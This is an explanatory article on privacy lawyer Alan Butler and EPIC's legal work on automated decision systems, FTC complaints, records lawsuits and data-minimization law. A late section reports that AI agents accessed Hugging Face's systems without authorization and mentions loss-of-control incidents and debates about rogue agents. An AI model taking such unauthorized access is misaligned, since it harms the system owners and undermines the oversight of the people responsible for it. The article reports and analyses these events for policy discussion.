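# Alan Butler and EPIC on AI accountability and privacy law

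## Alan Butler, EPIC and the harms they want the law to address

Alan Butler, an American privacy lawyer, is executive director and president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., founded in 1994. Its stated purpose is to protect privacy, freedom of expression and democratic values. Its lawyers sue government agencies and companies, file complaints with regulators, advise courts and help legislators write bills. AI is only one part of its work. The top items in EPIC's September 2026 newsletter were a lawsuit over the Trump administration's plan for "State Citizenship Lists", a California law against addictive social media features for users under 16 (EPIC had helped amend the bill), and a brief against a police search of phone location data.

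Butler joined EPIC in 2011 and, according to EPIC's staff biography, *Alan Butler*, managed its litigation before he became its head. That job included the amicus program, which files briefs to advise courts in cases where EPIC is not a party. His biographies single out his brief in *Riley v. California*, the 2014 case in which the Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they arrest. The Court cited the brief in its opinion, though a citation in a unanimous decision is weak evidence that the brief changed the result. Butler has also argued EPIC's cases in two federal appeals courts and in the supreme courts of New Mexico and New Jersey.

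EPIC (2020) announced on April 21 that Butler's predecessor, Marc Rotenberg, was leaving and named Butler, then general counsel, interim executive director. The board gave him the permanent post in early 2021 after a six-month international search, according to an interview with him by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. EPIC filed its complaint about the hiring-software company HireVue and its suit for the records of a federal AI commission in Rotenberg's last year, when Butler ran the litigation but did not lead the organization. Butler's staff wrote EPIC's later AI reports after he took charge. Calli Schroeder directs the AI program and John Davisson directs enforcement, according to EPIC's staff list.

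### Some legal terms

EPIC cannot order a company to do anything, so it relies on bodies that can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection agency, and Section 5 of its founding act bans unfair and deceptive trade practices. The ban is not limited to particular technologies, so advocates can ask the FTC to apply it to new kinds of software. For example, in *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, Upturn, another nonprofit, asked the agency to act against screening companies that reject tenants because of their criminal, eviction or credit histories. However, the FTC chooses its own cases and does not have to act on a complaint.

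A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute themselves, without waiting for an agency to act. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. A federal floor allows stronger state laws, while a federal ceiling overrides them.

When Butler took over at EPIC, the two sticking points in talks on a federal privacy law were private lawsuits and the preemption of state law, and he was already looking to the states. He told IAPP that Americans had waited "for 20-plus years" for federal action on privacy, and that the states could "drive the demand" for a national system. He also wanted a dedicated data protection agency. The published interview does not mention AI, but Butler complained that technology had spread in workplaces, schools and health-related settings "divorced from any direct regulatory regimes", and EPIC's case about AI largely extends that complaint.

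### Decisions out of sight

EPIC's AI work is based on the view that software already helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a public benefit, and that the people affected often do not know it. EPIC calls such software an automated decision-making system. The term covers any tool that aids or replaces a human decision, from a simple scoresheet to machine learning.

EPIC's *Screening & Scoring* project page describes job applicants who face voice analysis and résumé scanners, tenants whom private companies screen for landlords, and families whom child welfare agencies rate for risk. EPIC objects to bias in these tools. It also objects that people who do not know a score exists, or what went into it, cannot correct a wrong entry or contest the result, which would be a problem even if the tool were fairly accurate. Vendors often refuse to disclose how their products work, and outside validation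 is often missing, so even the agency that relies on a score may not know how good it is.

The main evidence for this view is *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*, which EPIC (2022) published on November 1. Its four authors spent 14 months looking for automated systems in one city's government. They did legal research, conducted interviews and filed public records requests (more than 20, according to Digital Government Hub's catalog entry on the report, also titled *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*). They found 29 systems at 20 agencies, and added four case studies and two vignettes meant to convey what being screened feels like.

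More than a third of the systems serve policing or criminal justice, including license plate readers, gunshot detectors, a gang database, and tools that predict whether a young offender will reoffend. The others are spread across city government. The table on the web page for EPIC's report *Screened & Scored in D.C.* lists a university tool that predicts which students will not graduate and a questionnaire-based score that helps caseworkers decide which homeless people get housing first. The city has a second, longer assessment for people who seem highly vulnerable but score too low on the first to qualify for permanent supportive housing.

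Three of the systems show how much EPIC could and could not learn.

The D.C. Housing Authority uses **RentGrow**, a private service, to screen out housing applicants who are predicted not to pay on time. On March 25, EPIC (2021) asked the authority for its policies, training documents, and any validation studies, lists of data sources and reports of inaccuracies. The authority released records in August, including two contracts from 2018, draft screening procedures and a sample of the letter that tells applicants they are ineligible. EPIC's list of the released records includes no validation study for RentGrow. Three years later, EPIC (2024) and the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued RentGrow under D.C. consumer law, alleging that its automated reports contain serious errors and biases.

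**FraudCaster**, a product of the Thomson Reuters subsidiary Pondera, gives people on food assistance a fraud risk score. According to documents that EPIC (2021) obtained, it combines the agency's own records with third-party data, and "travel[ing] long distances to retailers" can make someone look riskier. A recipient with no supermarket nearby would do that every week. The city's contract was worth $295,000. In 2022, California officials found that more than half of 1.1 million claims that Pondera's software had flagged as suspicious were legitimate, which gives some idea of the error rate. Many false alarms may be tolerable if a caseworker checks flagged claims while payments continue, but they are not if payments stop first.

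The **pretrial risk assessment** recommends release conditions for people awaiting trial. It uses 43 factors in five categories: criminal history, the current charge, status in the criminal justice system, drug test results, and social and demographic attributes. In earlier work, EPIC had obtained a validation study of this tool and a report on its predictive bias, both from 2019. The complaint that these tools go untested is therefore true of only some of them.

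Six of the 12 city agencies that EPIC approached sent documents. Route Fifty's *How to reduce citizen harm from automated decision systems* reports that many agencies were unwilling to share information because vendors claimed trade secrets or other commercial protections. EPIC's web page still lists four agencies as not having answered: the public schools, the Department of Health Care Finance, the Child and Family Services Agency and the Department of Transportation.

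Twenty-nine is therefore a minimum, and it counts very different kinds of tools. One is a set of charts and downloadable data for planning schools, another rates companies that bid for city contracts, and a third picks out buildings for housing inspections. Few readers would call these AI, and none of them makes decisions about an individual resident's benefits or liberty. Thomas McBrien, a co-author, told Route Fifty that they chose D.C. because EPIC is there, so it isn't a random sample of American cities.

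The more serious gap is in the evidence about outcomes. EPIC wrote that people deserve to know whether these systems are accurate and fair "both on their own merits and compared to possible alternatives". Comparing them with alternatives is the right test, but it can't be done with an inventory built from contracts, manuals and interviews. It would require case files showing how many people a tool wrongly turned away, and the error rate of the caseworkers who would otherwise decide. The study is strong evidence that such systems are common in city government and hard for outsiders to examine, but much weaker evidence about how often they deny people something they were entitled to. It provides no evidence about private hiring because it covers only a government's tools.

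McBrien's advice to agencies was fairly modest. He said they should limit vendors by contract to the data they need, track where that data goes, have an outsider audit the tool before launch and again later (since accuracy can decay), and tell people when an algorithm has informed a decision about them. He added that agencies sometimes spend enormous sums repairing a bad system, money that could have hired more caseworkers.

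### Generative AI

EPIC extended the argument to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) in two reports titled *Generating Harms*. The first appeared in May 2023. EPIC's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *New EPIC Report Sheds Light on Generative A.I. Harms*, lists information manipulation, impersonation, data breaches, intellectual property theft, labor manipulation and discrimination. A year later, the sequel by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues (2024) added elections, privacy, the degradation of data and content licensing. Butler is not among the named contributors or editors.

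The election chapter is a collection of cases. Days before New Hampshire's primary, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in it. In Slovakia, someone posted fake audio of a party leader discussing how to rig the election, and his party then lost. Politicians have also begun to dismiss genuine recordings of themselves as AI fakes. These cases show that the abuse happens, but Fergusson and colleagues do not estimate how many votes it changed, and a party that loses after a fake recording may have lost for other reasons.

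EPIC's privacy chapter makes a stronger argument, because the harm it describes does not depend on what a model later does. The chapter relies on data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and use only the data needed for what the person asked for. A parent who posts a photo of their children on social media has not asked an AI developer for anything, yet the developer may copy the photo and train a model on it. EPIC considers that a wrong in itself. The chapter also includes the obvious counterargument, in a passage from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that models perform better with more data. A strict rule would make models less capable, and EPIC's position is that developers should accept that.

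EPIC has since continued to publish on similar topics. The 2026 entries in its *Publications* include a study of manipulative opt-out processes, a model design code for online services that children use, and a paper on health data.

### Present harm and future risk

EPIC put present harm before speculative risk, at least as of 2024, according to its staff. In her introduction to the second *Generating Harms* report, Schroeder wrote of "industry efforts to pivot harms discussions to hypothetical future existential risks" and called this an effort to distract. In the press release, *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), EPIC's staff added that the hypothetical harms "evoke science fiction". Schroeder was making a claim about the industry's motive as well as about priorities, but her introduction offers no evidence of that motive.

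Butler himself seems to share this ranking, but that is an inference from the work he has chosen. His 2021 interview and his writing on state AI laws do not compare the two kinds of harm. In The Record's *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation* (2025), he spoke of "significant risks and challenges posed by the deployment" of AI systems, which is compatible with either priority. Three days later, in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) credited states with "identifying emerging problems and future risks" and called this a sign of a healthy system. He did not say which future risks he meant, but he evidently does not think the law should wait until an injury has occurred.

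The objection that EPIC's emphasis neglects severe risks from capable AI agents is stronger now than it was in 2024. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. On September 16 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for mandatory government standards and independent evaluation before deployment. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen also signed, so Schroeder's description of the subject as an industry diversion no longer fits everyone who raises it. Although the letter is not about EPIC, it bears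 on EPIC's methods because a lawsuit or a complaint usually follows an injury, and some injuries would be too large for damages to repair.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts Butler's main public positions over the past year. They concern federal attempts to override state law and do not directly answer this objection. He was on the program of a November town hall whose organizers asked whether the alarm among AI developers was "overstated or timely", but EPIC's announcement of the event, *AI and The Future of Law, Health, Society, and Democracy*, includes no answer from him.

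Other advocates of corporate accountability have offered something like a reply. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argued that talk of "rogue" agents can thwart investigations by directing attention to the model's behavior and away from the design environment and management's decisions. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise urged the government to examine systemic failures. If they are right, an agent that breaks into someone's computers is a product that a company designed or supervised badly, and EPIC's legal approach to a tenant-screening company could extend to it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is already trying this. In September it sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an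 injunction instead of damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported.

This reply is weakest for systems that no one has deployed yet, because most of what EPIC has documented happens when somebody uses a system on people. Schroeder's strictest demand, in EPIC's 2024 press release, also concerns deployment: companies that cannot make generative AI safe to deploy should keep it off the market. ARI and its co-signers also complained about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Neither a tenant's right to contest a score nor a rule that applies only on the day of release addresses those incidents.

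## Using existing law: records suits, FTC complaints and court briefs

EPIC's inventory of D.C. systems depended on records requests, and several agencies never answered. A requester who gets no answer can sue, and EPIC had already done so against a federal advisory body on AI. EPIC won both main rulings, so the case is a good test of how much a records suit can achieve.

### The suit against the AI commission

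Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the President on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The other 14 members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and the head of Google's cloud AI business, so companies that could expect to sell AI to the government had executives on the commission. According to EPIC, the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings in its first year, but opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public.

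EPIC sued the commission and the Defense Department on September 27, 2019, after both failed to produce the records it had requested. Rotenberg was EPIC's president then, but by the second major ruling, in June 2020, Butler was interim executive director.

The suit relied on two statutes. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already has. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires committees that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request. The commission denied that either law applied to it.

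Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC a preliminary injunction, but on December 3, 2019 he ruled that the commission was an agency under FOIA. Congress had created it as an establishment in the executive branch, the exact phrase FOIA uses in defining an agency. The same law exempted another new body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA but did not exempt this one. McFadden wrote that "Congress could have hardly been clearer," as quoted in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020).

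The government then tried to use that ruling against EPIC, arguing that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. Several earlier decisions seemed to support this argument, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected it on June 1, 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. McFadden pointed out that federal law has two definitions of "agency". The definition in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies operate, covers only bodies with "substantial independent authority", such as the power to make binding decisions. Congress gave FOIA a wider definition in 1974. The commission could only study and recommend, so it was an agency for FOIA purposes alone. The earlier decisions had considered only the narrower definition and did not prevent a body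 like this from also being an advisory committee.

The government also objected that two sets of duties would be wasteful and contradictory. McFadden thought they were compatible because the commission would hand over old records on request and publish new ones as it worked.

This reasoning also led McFadden to dismiss EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, since the commission wasn't an agency under that Act. FACA has no private right of action, so EPIC got its order through mandamus, a remedy that compels an official to perform a clear legal duty. Congress could prevent a similar ruling on any future AI commission by exempting it from both FOIA and FACA in a few words, as it had done for the Solarium Commission.

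The commission released thousands of pages of records to EPIC in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. They gave the public its first look at the closed working group meetings. One internal report noted the "draconian" consequences of China's use of AI, yet described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for the technology. A presentation from an outside party endorsed hiring tools like HireVue's, which EPIC was challenging at the FTC, and claimed that "reducing time-to-hire is as important as making good decisions". EPIC also obtained emails from Schmidt and from the Oracle and Amazon executives. The records are useful evidence of what the commissioners were reading, but they don't show that the commissioners agreed with the outside presentation.

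The commission held public meetings after the June ruling and approved its final report on March 1, 2021. It recommended risk assessments for federal AI, an independent auditor and a task force to propose legal restrictions. EPIC had asked for express, binding limits on the use of AI, but the commission proposed none for Congress to enact and declined to endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. EPIC (2021) announced a settlement on July 7 that resolved its claim for attorney's fees, and the commission disbanded that October. The suit opened the commission's process to the public, and some of the recommended safeguards resemble ones EPIC had long advocated, but the records don't establish that the public meetings led the commission to include them.

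### HireVue and the unfairness test

In its FTC complaints, EPIC usually asks the agency to investigate a company, order it to stop a practice and impose conditions on its future conduct. The complaints rest mainly on Section 5's test for an unfair practice: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

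EPIC applied this test to HireVue in a complaint dated November 6, 2019, while Rotenberg still led the organization. HireVue sold video interviews and games that scored job applicants for more than 700 employers. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score and the words used determined the rest. Applicants could not see their scores or the factors behind them.

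EPIC alleged two injuries to applicants: a loss of privacy from the secret analysis of "tens of thousands" of data points about each of them, and a financial loss from missed job opportunities. The financial injury is harder to prove because every hiring method turns people down, so EPIC would need to show that HireVue turned down the wrong people. EPIC said the company had not established that its scores were accurate, but that does not show they were inaccurate.

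The avoidability argument was much better. Applicants could not opt out or meaningfully challenge an assessment, and because so many large employers used the product, avoiding it meant giving up a lot of jobs.

As for benefits, EPIC argued that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting the data and that employers had long had other ways to judge applicants. This argument effectively puts the burden of proof on the company, but in a real case the FTC would bear it. HireVue would have replied that its product reduces human bias. EPIC answered that HireVue built its models from data on an employer's current top performers, so the software could repeat whatever bias had shaped the existing staff.

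EPIC also argued that HireVue violated the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, and that these principles count as "established public policies" under the FTC Act. The Act lets the agency consider such policies as evidence but forbids using them as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. Such a finding would therefore still require a showing of injury, which the OECD principles could only help support.

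EPIC's separate deception claim also had a weakness. EPIC said HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition, relying on an FTC definition broad enough to include software that reads emotions from a face. But in the fuller sentence quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of the *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), HireVue denies that it uses facial recognition or tracks features "for identity recognition purposes". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that HireVue wasn't identifying people, which may well have been true. Whether the statement misled applicants depends on whether they would have understood the difference between identifying a person and analyzing their face.

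On January 12, 2021, HireVue said it would stop using facial analysis. It acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern", according to EPIC (2021). HireVue kept analyzing speech, intonation and behavior. Facial analysis had accounted for less than a third of a score, according to HireVue's own figures, and EPIC's objection to secret scoring applied equally to the remaining analysis.

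An FTC spokeswoman confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the agency had received the complaint but declined to say more, and no public FTC action against HireVue followed, so the agency's role is hard to see. EPIC probably contributed to the pressure on the company, but HireVue also faced critical press coverage, and an Illinois law requiring transparency and consent for AI video interviews took effect in January 2020. The episode is better evidence that a complaint can embarrass a company than that Section 5 applies to hiring software.

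### The petition for a rule

On February 3, 2020, EPIC went beyond complaints about individual companies and asked the FTC for a general rule on AI in commerce. Rotenberg signed as president and Butler as general counsel, along with John Davisson, Christine Bannan and Ben Winters.

A trade regulation rule defines unfair or deceptive practices in advance, and breaking it violates Section 5. In its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, EPIC argued that a written rule would also deny companies the defense that they lacked fair notice of which practices were unlawful, which LabMD had raised when it fought an FTC data security case. The FTC may start this process only if it has reason to believe that the unfair practices are "prevalent". To show prevalence, EPIC described HireVue, the face-search company Clearview AI, an Airbnb patent for scoring a guest's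 "trustworthiness", and a secret rating of tennis players that included children under 13. It also cited a survey in which 37% of businesses said they used some form of AI.

That survey shows that AI was common, but it doesn't show that unfair AI was common. The petition was also vague about the remedy. EPIC asked for a rule requiring accountability, transparency and fairness but proposed no text, although the statute requires the FTC to define the forbidden acts "with specificity".

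In August 2022 the FTC opened a broader proceeding. In its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), it asked whether it should write new rules on how companies collect and use personal data. EPIC had petitioned for a rulemaking, but other consumer and civil rights groups had also asked for one, so the notice was not simply a response to EPIC. Butler, by then EPIC's executive director, is one of ten named authors on its response that November.

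The response, *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022), was far more specific than the petition. It asked the FTC to treat the use of an automated decision-making system as unfair and deceptive unless the company had first shown that the system works, gives accurate results and has no impermissible bias. This would have solved the main problem with the HireVue complaint, because a company's failure to test its product would itself be a violation, and nobody would need to prove how many applicants it had wronged. The response also called for companies to disclose a system's logic, inputs and training data, and for bans on emotion recognition and on facial recognition that searches for one face among many.

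The FTC received about 11,000 comments, one of its officials told The Record. At one point the agency aimed to publish proposed rules within a few months, with algorithmic accountability among the topics, according to The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say*. After the change of administration, the FTC still listed a "potential" surveillance rule in its September 2025 agenda, which was otherwise devoted to deregulatory plans. By January 2026, six years after EPIC's petition, the FTC had neither proposed nor adopted a rule. That month the head of its consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

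### OpenAI and what its customers build

EPIC returned to individual complaints on October 29, 2024, when it filed one against OpenAI. Davisson, Calli Schroeder and Grant Fergusson signed it. Butler led EPIC but did not sign the complaint.

Much of EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) follows the pattern of its HireVue complaint. EPIC alleged that OpenAI acted unfairly by copying personal data from the web to train its models. It argued that people could not reasonably avoid this, because they would have to discover that OpenAI had their data and then persuade it to retrain the model. EPIC also alleged that OpenAI deceived people by saying its models do not store copies of training information, and cited an experiment in which researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce raw training data. For standards of conduct, it again cited the OECD principles,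 along with a White House blueprint and a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked three months after the filing.

The newer argument concerned OpenAI's customers, companies that build products on its models through an API, a connection that lets their software call the model directly. Under the "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company violates Section 5 if it gives others the means to commit unfair or deceptive acts. EPIC argued that OpenAI did this by supplying models it knew to be prone to false and biased output, and that customers could not repair the underlying model. One of its examples involved the real estate brokerage Redfin, which found in 2023 that users could get ChatGPT to filter home listings in ways that plainly violated the Fair Housing Act. OpenAI withdrew its real estate plugins a month after releasing them.

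This theory matters because it would let the FTC act against one developer where it would otherwise have to pursue thousands of deployers. It has since become much harder to use. In December 2025 the agency withdrew its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners recognized three situations in which the theory may apply:

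- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use the product to break the law.

ChatGPT has obvious legitimate uses, so it isn't inherently deceptive, and EPIC did not accuse OpenAI of writing its customers' advertising. The remaining basis for liability is knowledge. EPIC alleged that OpenAI knew about flaws in its models, but the Rytr order requires knowledge of what the customer will do. On that reading, this part of the complaint would probably fail.

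However, the commissioners' reasoning fits Rytr better than OpenAI. They quoted the chairman's earlier dissent, which said the old theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters. But EPIC also described honest businesses whose chatbots mislead people because the model made an error, and the comparison doesn't cover those cases because a pencil doesn't invent facts. The claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own models is also largely unaffected, since the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

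In the complaint, EPIC criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks, for covering cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy but not accuracy and bias. It also dismissed "far-flung existential risks". The framework did omit accuracy and bias, but EPIC's dismissal looks less justified now, because less than two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that involved both cybersecurity and autonomy.

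The FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas over possible consumer protection violations, in a probe that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. There is no good reason to credit EPIC with the probe, which started well over a year after EPIC's complaint and also covers Anthropic, which EPIC had not accused. The FTC was also looking into OpenAI before the complaint, which EPIC (2024) presented as building on investigations already under way.

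### Section 230 in the courts

An amicus brief costs less than a lawsuit and doesn't need a regulator to take an interest, but EPIC can only address the questions that someone else's case raises. For years the most important of these questions has been how far Section 230 protects online companies. This 1996 provision bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post.

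In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. When the case reached the Supreme Court, EPIC filed a brief in support of neither party in December 2022, with Butler as counsel of record. EPIC argued that Section 230 bars claims that hold a service responsible for someone else's words, but not claims about the company's own conduct, such as how it designed a product.

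Google's side argued that recommending is part of publishing. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a site with billions of videos has to rank them somehow. If plaintiffs could get around Section 230 by suing over the ranking, they could rewrite almost any claim about a harmful post as a claim about the algorithm that displayed it.

This is a serious problem for EPIC's reading. In *Gonzalez*, the family would have had nothing to sue over if the same algorithm had recommended cooking videos, so their complaint about design was hard to separate from the videos' content. EPIC's distinction works better where a feature causes harm regardless of what it displays, or where the company itself made a false statement.

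In May 2023 the Court declined to address Section 230, saying that the complaint appeared to state little, if any, plausible claim. It sent the case back in a short unsigned opinion without endorsing either reading.

In June 2025, EPIC presented its reading of the law to a federal appeals court in *California v. Meta*. The states in that case accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. These facts suit EPIC's argument much better because a court can decide whether Meta misdescribed its own products without holding it responsible for any user's post.

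Section 230 may apply differently to chatbots because it covers only information that somebody else provided. A search engine that links to a defamatory page passes on another person's words, but a chatbot generates new sentences, even if it was trained on other people's writing. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez* that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging existing content and so would not be protected. The Court has not ruled on the question.

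## What Butler and EPIC want privacy and AI laws to require

EPIC's complaints and briefs have to fit new technology into statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. On July 30, 2025, Butler told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what laws he wanted Congress to write instead. He inherited some of these proposals, and his testimony quoted Rotenberg, who had warned another Senate committee in 2001 that without legal standards the country could drift into "a world of privacy notices and warning labels".

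### The rule Butler wants

In *Protecting the Virtual You*, Butler rejected notice and choice, the approach that permits a data practice once the company has disclosed it and the user has agreed. He argued that notice doesn't limit data practices, because the company picks its own purposes and a rule that only requires disclosure rewards it for listing as many as possible, as broadly as possible. Choice assumes that people read the policy and could refuse it, but in practice refusing means giving up the service, and there are many services people can't do without.

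Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau until January 2025, described the same problem in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing. He said that in every case his bureau brought, the company's lawyers argued that the practice was legal because it was in the privacy policy. The FTC still restricted several of those companies, so disclosure isn't a complete defense under current law, but the agency has to overcome that argument each time.

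Butler would replace this approach with data minimization. Collection and use would have to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the customer's request, and the company would have to delete the data once it no longer needed them for that purpose. He cited Europe's privacy law as a sign that many companies already follow such a rule. That is only partly right, because the passage he quoted limits data to what is necessary for "the purposes for which they are processed", and the company largely chooses those purposes. Butler's rule is stricter because the customer's request sets the purpose.

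Butler wants a stricter test for sensitive data, such as health records, fingerprints and precise location. The data must be "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain the service. Some uses, such as transfers to another company, would also need opt-in consent, and nobody could sell sensitive data. He would also ban advertising that relies on personal data collected across websites and over time. A café's loyalty card would probably still be allowed, since the customer asks for it and the café uses its own sales records.

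Suppose a map app wants to sell its users' location histories to a data broker. Under a disclosure-based law like Virginia's, as Butler describes it, the app can do so if its privacy policy lists the sale as a purpose. Virginia also requires consent for sensitive data, so the app may have to ask, but a driver in a hurry will probably agree. Butler adds that the law exempts pseudonymous data, so the app might avoid asking by storing trips under a device number instead of a name. Butler's own rule would let the app use a driver's location to give directions, because it needs the location to do that, but would not let it sell the location, even if the driver agreed.

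His rule is harder to apply if the app keeps old trips to predict traffic. Better predictions improve everyone's directions, but the app doesn't strictly need last month's trips to direct a driver today. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, whose members make software for other businesses, made the general point at the hearing that a minimization standard has to let products improve over time. Butler's test allows data that are necessary to "maintain" a service, but he didn't say whether that includes improving it. The answer matters a great deal for AI because developers often train models on data that people supplied for some other reason.

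As evidence that weak laws dominate, Butler cites the grades that EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, gave the 19 general privacy laws that states had passed. Eight received an F and none received an A. Butler said that 16 states had largely followed Virginia, whose law came from a bill that technology companies had lobbied to weaken in Washington State. Goodloe described nearly the same set of laws as "remarkably consistent" and offered them to Congress as common ground. The two mostly agree about what the laws contain, but Goodloe sees their similarity as consensus, while Butler sees it as the result of lobbying. The grades don't settle this disagreement because they measure how far a law falls short of EPIC's model, not how much harm people suffer under that law.

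Butler's preferred example is Maryland, which in 2024 adopted strong data minimization rules and banned the sale of sensitive data. Ten states introduced bills with similar minimization rules in 2025. Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that also included a private right of action, but the governor vetoed it.

### Who should enforce it

Butler wants individuals, state authorities and a federal agency all to have the power to enforce a privacy law. He also wants the federal law to set minimum protections that states can exceed. He supports private lawsuits mostly because companies collect too much data for one agency, or even 50, to police. He also wants statutory damages, which the law fixes in advance. Federal law already sets $2,500 for disclosing someone's video rentals and up to $500 for an illegal telemarketing call. Fixed sums would help in cases like HireVue's, where a rejected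 applicant's loss is hard to prove.

Butler's main example is the Illinois biometric privacy law of 2008, which lets individuals sue. Litigation under the law forced Clearview AI to stop selling its face-search system to private companies. EPIC had also described Clearview in a 2020 petition to the FTC, but that petition has produced no rule. The comparison supports Butler's argument for letting individuals sue, though it rests on a single case about an unusually aggressive product. He also said that states where only the attorney general can sue have seen little enforcement.

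Another witness, Paul Martino, whose Main Street Privacy Coalition represents consumer-facing businesses, objected to "gotcha lawsuits" against companies that are trying to comply. He preferred state laws that give a business notice and a chance to correct its mistake. He also complained that the private right of action in a recent federal bill applied mainly to businesses like his members and hardly at all to the large technology companies that process data for them. That complaint is fair, but Congress could address it by letting people sue the processors too. Goodloe wanted regulators to lead so that companies would face consistent expectations.

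Joel Thayer, who runs a think tank, said that Texas's attorney general had won $1.4 billion from Google, while consumers who sued Apple under California law got $95 million, about a third of which went to their lawyers. The cases involved different companies and different conduct, so the gap is weak evidence of which type of enforcement works better. Thayer objected to private suits "alone", but Butler had not proposed relying on them alone.

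A chance to correct mistakes makes sense for a faulty privacy notice, but it helps much less when a person has already lost an apartment.

### Why privacy law is AI law

In his testimony, Butler said almost nothing about AI models themselves. He said that AI was "supercharging" a privacy crisis in which companies use profiles to raise prices and to deny people benefits, housing and jobs. Privacy law can limit these systems because they need data. If brokers can't sell people's histories, a tenant-screening company has less information to use in its scores, and Clearview has no product without scraped photographs. A limit on data also works before anyone has built a model, and it can be enforced without examining the model.

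It can't do everything, though. A landlord can plausibly say that an applicant's eviction record is necessary, and a screening company can produce a biased score from data it obtained lawfully. EPIC therefore also wants separate rules for AI. In *AI Legislation Scorecard* (June 2024), Williams called strong privacy laws "a key step" against the worst current AI risks and said AI legislation should supplement them.

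### The scorecard

The scorecard is a checklist of ten criteria for judging a state or federal bill, with no points or passing mark. Kara Williams wrote it while she was a law fellow at EPIC. Five colleagues contributed, but Butler is not named among them.

Williams wants a bill to define AI by its function, as broadly as EPIC defines automated decision-making systems, and to apply even when the system is only one factor in a decision. Otherwise an employer could avoid the law by having a manager approve each result. Her definition of algorithmic discrimination includes worse effects on a protected group as well as worse treatment, and she wants an outright ban because "a duty of care alone is not sufficient". The ban would be hard to comply with because few selection methods produce identical results for every group, and the scorecard gives no threshold for how large a difference would count.

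Her **data minimization** rule differs from Butler's. A developer could train a product on personal data if the data were necessary and proportionate, the person had expressly consented, and the use fit the context in which the company collected the data. Butler's basic test depends only on what the person asked for, so it would bar training for an unrelated product, while Williams would allow it with separate consent in a compatible context. Her rule would still prohibit most scraping of personal data from the web. She would also require developers to delete the source data when training ends or within two years, whichever comes first. Deletion protects privacy but makes auditing harder, since an auditor who finds bias in a three-year-old model could no longer examine its source data.

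On **impact assessments and testing**, developers would have to prove to deployers, before anyone used a system, that it works for its intended purpose and does not discriminate. Independent auditors would check the system at least once a year. Deployers would have to send the results to the regulator without being asked, and stop using any system that showed signs of bias until they had fixed it. EPIC's 2022 comments to the FTC proposed a similar shift in the burden of proof.

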